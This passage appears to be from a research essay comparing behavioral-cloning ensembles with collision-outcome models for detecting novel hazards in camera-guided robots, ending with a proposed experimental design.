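Suppose every demonstration drives straight down a corridor, and five cloned policies all learn to steer at 0, where −1 is left and 1 is right. Since the correct steering was always 0, the networks could have learned it without using the camera image. If so, an unknown object in the corridor would not change their outputs. The five policies would still agree, giving no warning before the robot drove into the object.

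Further on, the robot reaches a fork that appears in many demonstrations, where half of the experts went left and half went right. Each demonstration records the turn that the expert took, but not that the other turn was just as good. If each policy outputs only the turn that is more common in its own resample, the five policies will usually disagree. If each choice is like a coin toss, all five agree only one time in 16. When they disagree, the robot raises a false alarm, although both turns are safe.

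An *outcome model* predicts the result of each action instead. Here are made-up collision probabilities from five such networks, trained on driving that included collisions with other objects:

| Place | Action | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with object | Straight on | 0.05, 0.60, 0.10, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| | Pass on the left | 0.04, 0.08, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
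| Fork | Left | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| | Right | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| | Straight on, into the wall | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.0002 |

In the corridor, these networks had to use the image during training, because their labels depended on what was in front of the robot. The new object may therefore make their predictions disagree. With Lütjens and colleagues' weights of 25 for the mean and 200 for the variance, the penalty is 16.1 for going straight on and 1.5 for passing on the left. At their weight of 2 for time, the robot would pass on the left even if that took up to about seven time units longer.

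At the fork, the model predicts that both turns are safe, so the robot can take either without calling anyone. A worse mistake is possible if the policies are trained to minimise the squared steering error, because they may all learn the average of left and right, which is straight into the wall between the two branches. Their variance would be close to zero and so would not reveal the mistake, but the model would predict the crash. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list this kind of averaging among the open problems of imitation learning.

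The corridor example is an argument, not an experimental result, and real cloned policies might disagree there. In the driving test by Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, an imitation network's uncertainty rose when an unfamiliar obstacle appeared, though that network had to use the image to follow the track. An outcome model can also fail without warning if its networks share a mistake.

### No cost and no safe alternative

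Even a reliable warning doesn't determine how much progress the robot should give up to reduce the risk. The collision predictors of 2017 and 2018 used a cost function to make this tradeoff. Plain behavioral cloning only trains the robot to match the expert, so if the expert always drove fast in the corridor, slowing down counts as an error.

One way to obtain a cost is to infer it from the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that alternate between training a policy and inferring what the expert was avoiding. If the policy finds a shortcut that the expert never took, the method can mark it as forbidden. This works for walls and cliffs, but not for a hazard that the expert never encountered. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead gives an RL agent negative rewards for novelty. That would cover new hazards,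 but would probably cause false alarms too.

The robot also needs an alternative action. Seo and colleagues warn that a robot can detect its uncertainty and still be unable to act on it. RL robots have usually tried several speeds and headings, while the robot in the corridor has only examples of going straight on. *Physical AI* (2026) attributes such failures to data coverage and other training choices, not to supervised learning itself. Demonstrations of passing various obstacles might therefore help even if none of those obstacles was a pallet.

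An imitation learner can stop without having been shown how. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies an imitation learner that can abstain when the dynamics of its environment have changed, and provides guarantees without assuming what kind of change occurred. But the method requires unlabelled trajectories from the new environment, so it wouldn't suit a robot that meets the hazard on its first run there.

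Developers can also add examples of the safe response to the training data. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this by mixing automatically generated refusals into the training data of vision-language-action models. When safe and unsafe scenes looked alike or came with similar instructions, the models relied on superficial patterns. They apparently learned what a refusal looks like more than what makes a scene dangerous.

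### Experts at hand and benchmarks for task success

A robot that calls a person needs no collision model, cost function or alternative action. *Golden Handcuffs* also argues that in fully general environments an agent can't guarantee safety on its own, and its mentor needs to know only a safe action, not every possible catastrophe. Imitation learning already starts with an expert, so asking for help is a sensible thing to study first, which probably explains much of the imbalance.

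This reason is weaker once the robot leaves the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests for help can overwhelm the people answering them, add delays and defeat the purpose of an autonomous robot. They call for systems that also steer away from hazards without human help. One obstacle is that ensembles of very large models take too much computation. UNISafe suggests a way around this, because its ensemble consists of small networks separate from the policy. Defining "out-of-distribution" for a model pretrained on the internet is a harder problem.

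Researchers also have little incentive to work on avoidance if their benchmarks don't measure it. *HazardArena* notes that most manipulation benchmarks still prioritise completing the task. On such a benchmark, a robot that stops in front of an unfamiliar object scores zero, while one that pushes past it and finishes gets a full score.

This is changing with benchmarks such as *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models mainly on safety, in 66 scenarios with five types of robot. Even the strongest model sometimes completed its task unsafely. Changes to the layout or the camera images reduced safety considerably more than changes to the wording of instructions did. But new benchmarks may not be enough, since few researchers seem to have adopted the CARNOVEL benchmark.

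### A direct test

A direct comparison could start with a small simulated robot that navigates by camera. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a simple template. It trains an agent in a gridworld with a clear route to the goal, then places obstacles across that route for the test. The comparison would use the same approach with richer images and objects:

1. **Record two datasets of equal length in the same rooms.** In one, the robot explores slowly and collides with walls, posts and chairs. In the other, a person drives without collisions.
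2. **Train five networks on each dataset**, with the same design and resampling. One ensemble predicts the probability that a path ends in a collision. The other predicts how likely the expert would be to drive the path.
3. **Give both the same planner.** It compares the same set of paths, including an immediate stop, and adds a penalty for disagreement between the networks.
4. **Match their caution.** Adjust the penalties on separate familiar runs until both robots stop or detour unnecessarily in 5% of them.
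5. **Test both robots in the same new scenes**, without further training.

The scenes need to separate danger from unfamiliarity:

| Scene | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Familiar fork | Take either branch |
| New poster on the wall | Drive on |
| New object with room to pass | Steer around it |
| New object blocking the corridor | Stop |

The main scores would be collisions with the new objects, unnecessary stops and detours in the first two scenes, and the share of runs that end correctly. Stopping would count as success in the blocked corridor, so the robot would have no incentive to push through.

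Each robot should also drive with the uncertainty penalty switched off, and with a constant penalty like the one Kahn and colleagues tested. *SEVI* (2026), a method for RL on real robots, includes a similar check of whether adding epistemic uncertainty to predicted risk improves the decision to switch to a recovery policy.

A third robot would learn from the demonstrations and the recorded collisions. It would use the collisions only to train an outcome model, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a policy shouldn't copy the collisions.

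If the true collision rates were 20% and 10%, each robot would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs should cover many kinds of object, because 200 encounters with one pallet reveal little about other hazards. The researchers should also retrain each ensemble several times, since a single ensemble may be unusually good or bad.

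If the third robot did much better than the one trained on demonstrations alone, the lack of failure data would be a major cause of the difference. If the robot trained on demonstrations alone did as well as the one with collision data, the silent failure in the corridor would be less of a problem than argued. And if all three robots hit the new objects while their networks' outputs agreed, the fault would lie in the uncertainty estimates or the camera images, and changing the kind of training would help little.
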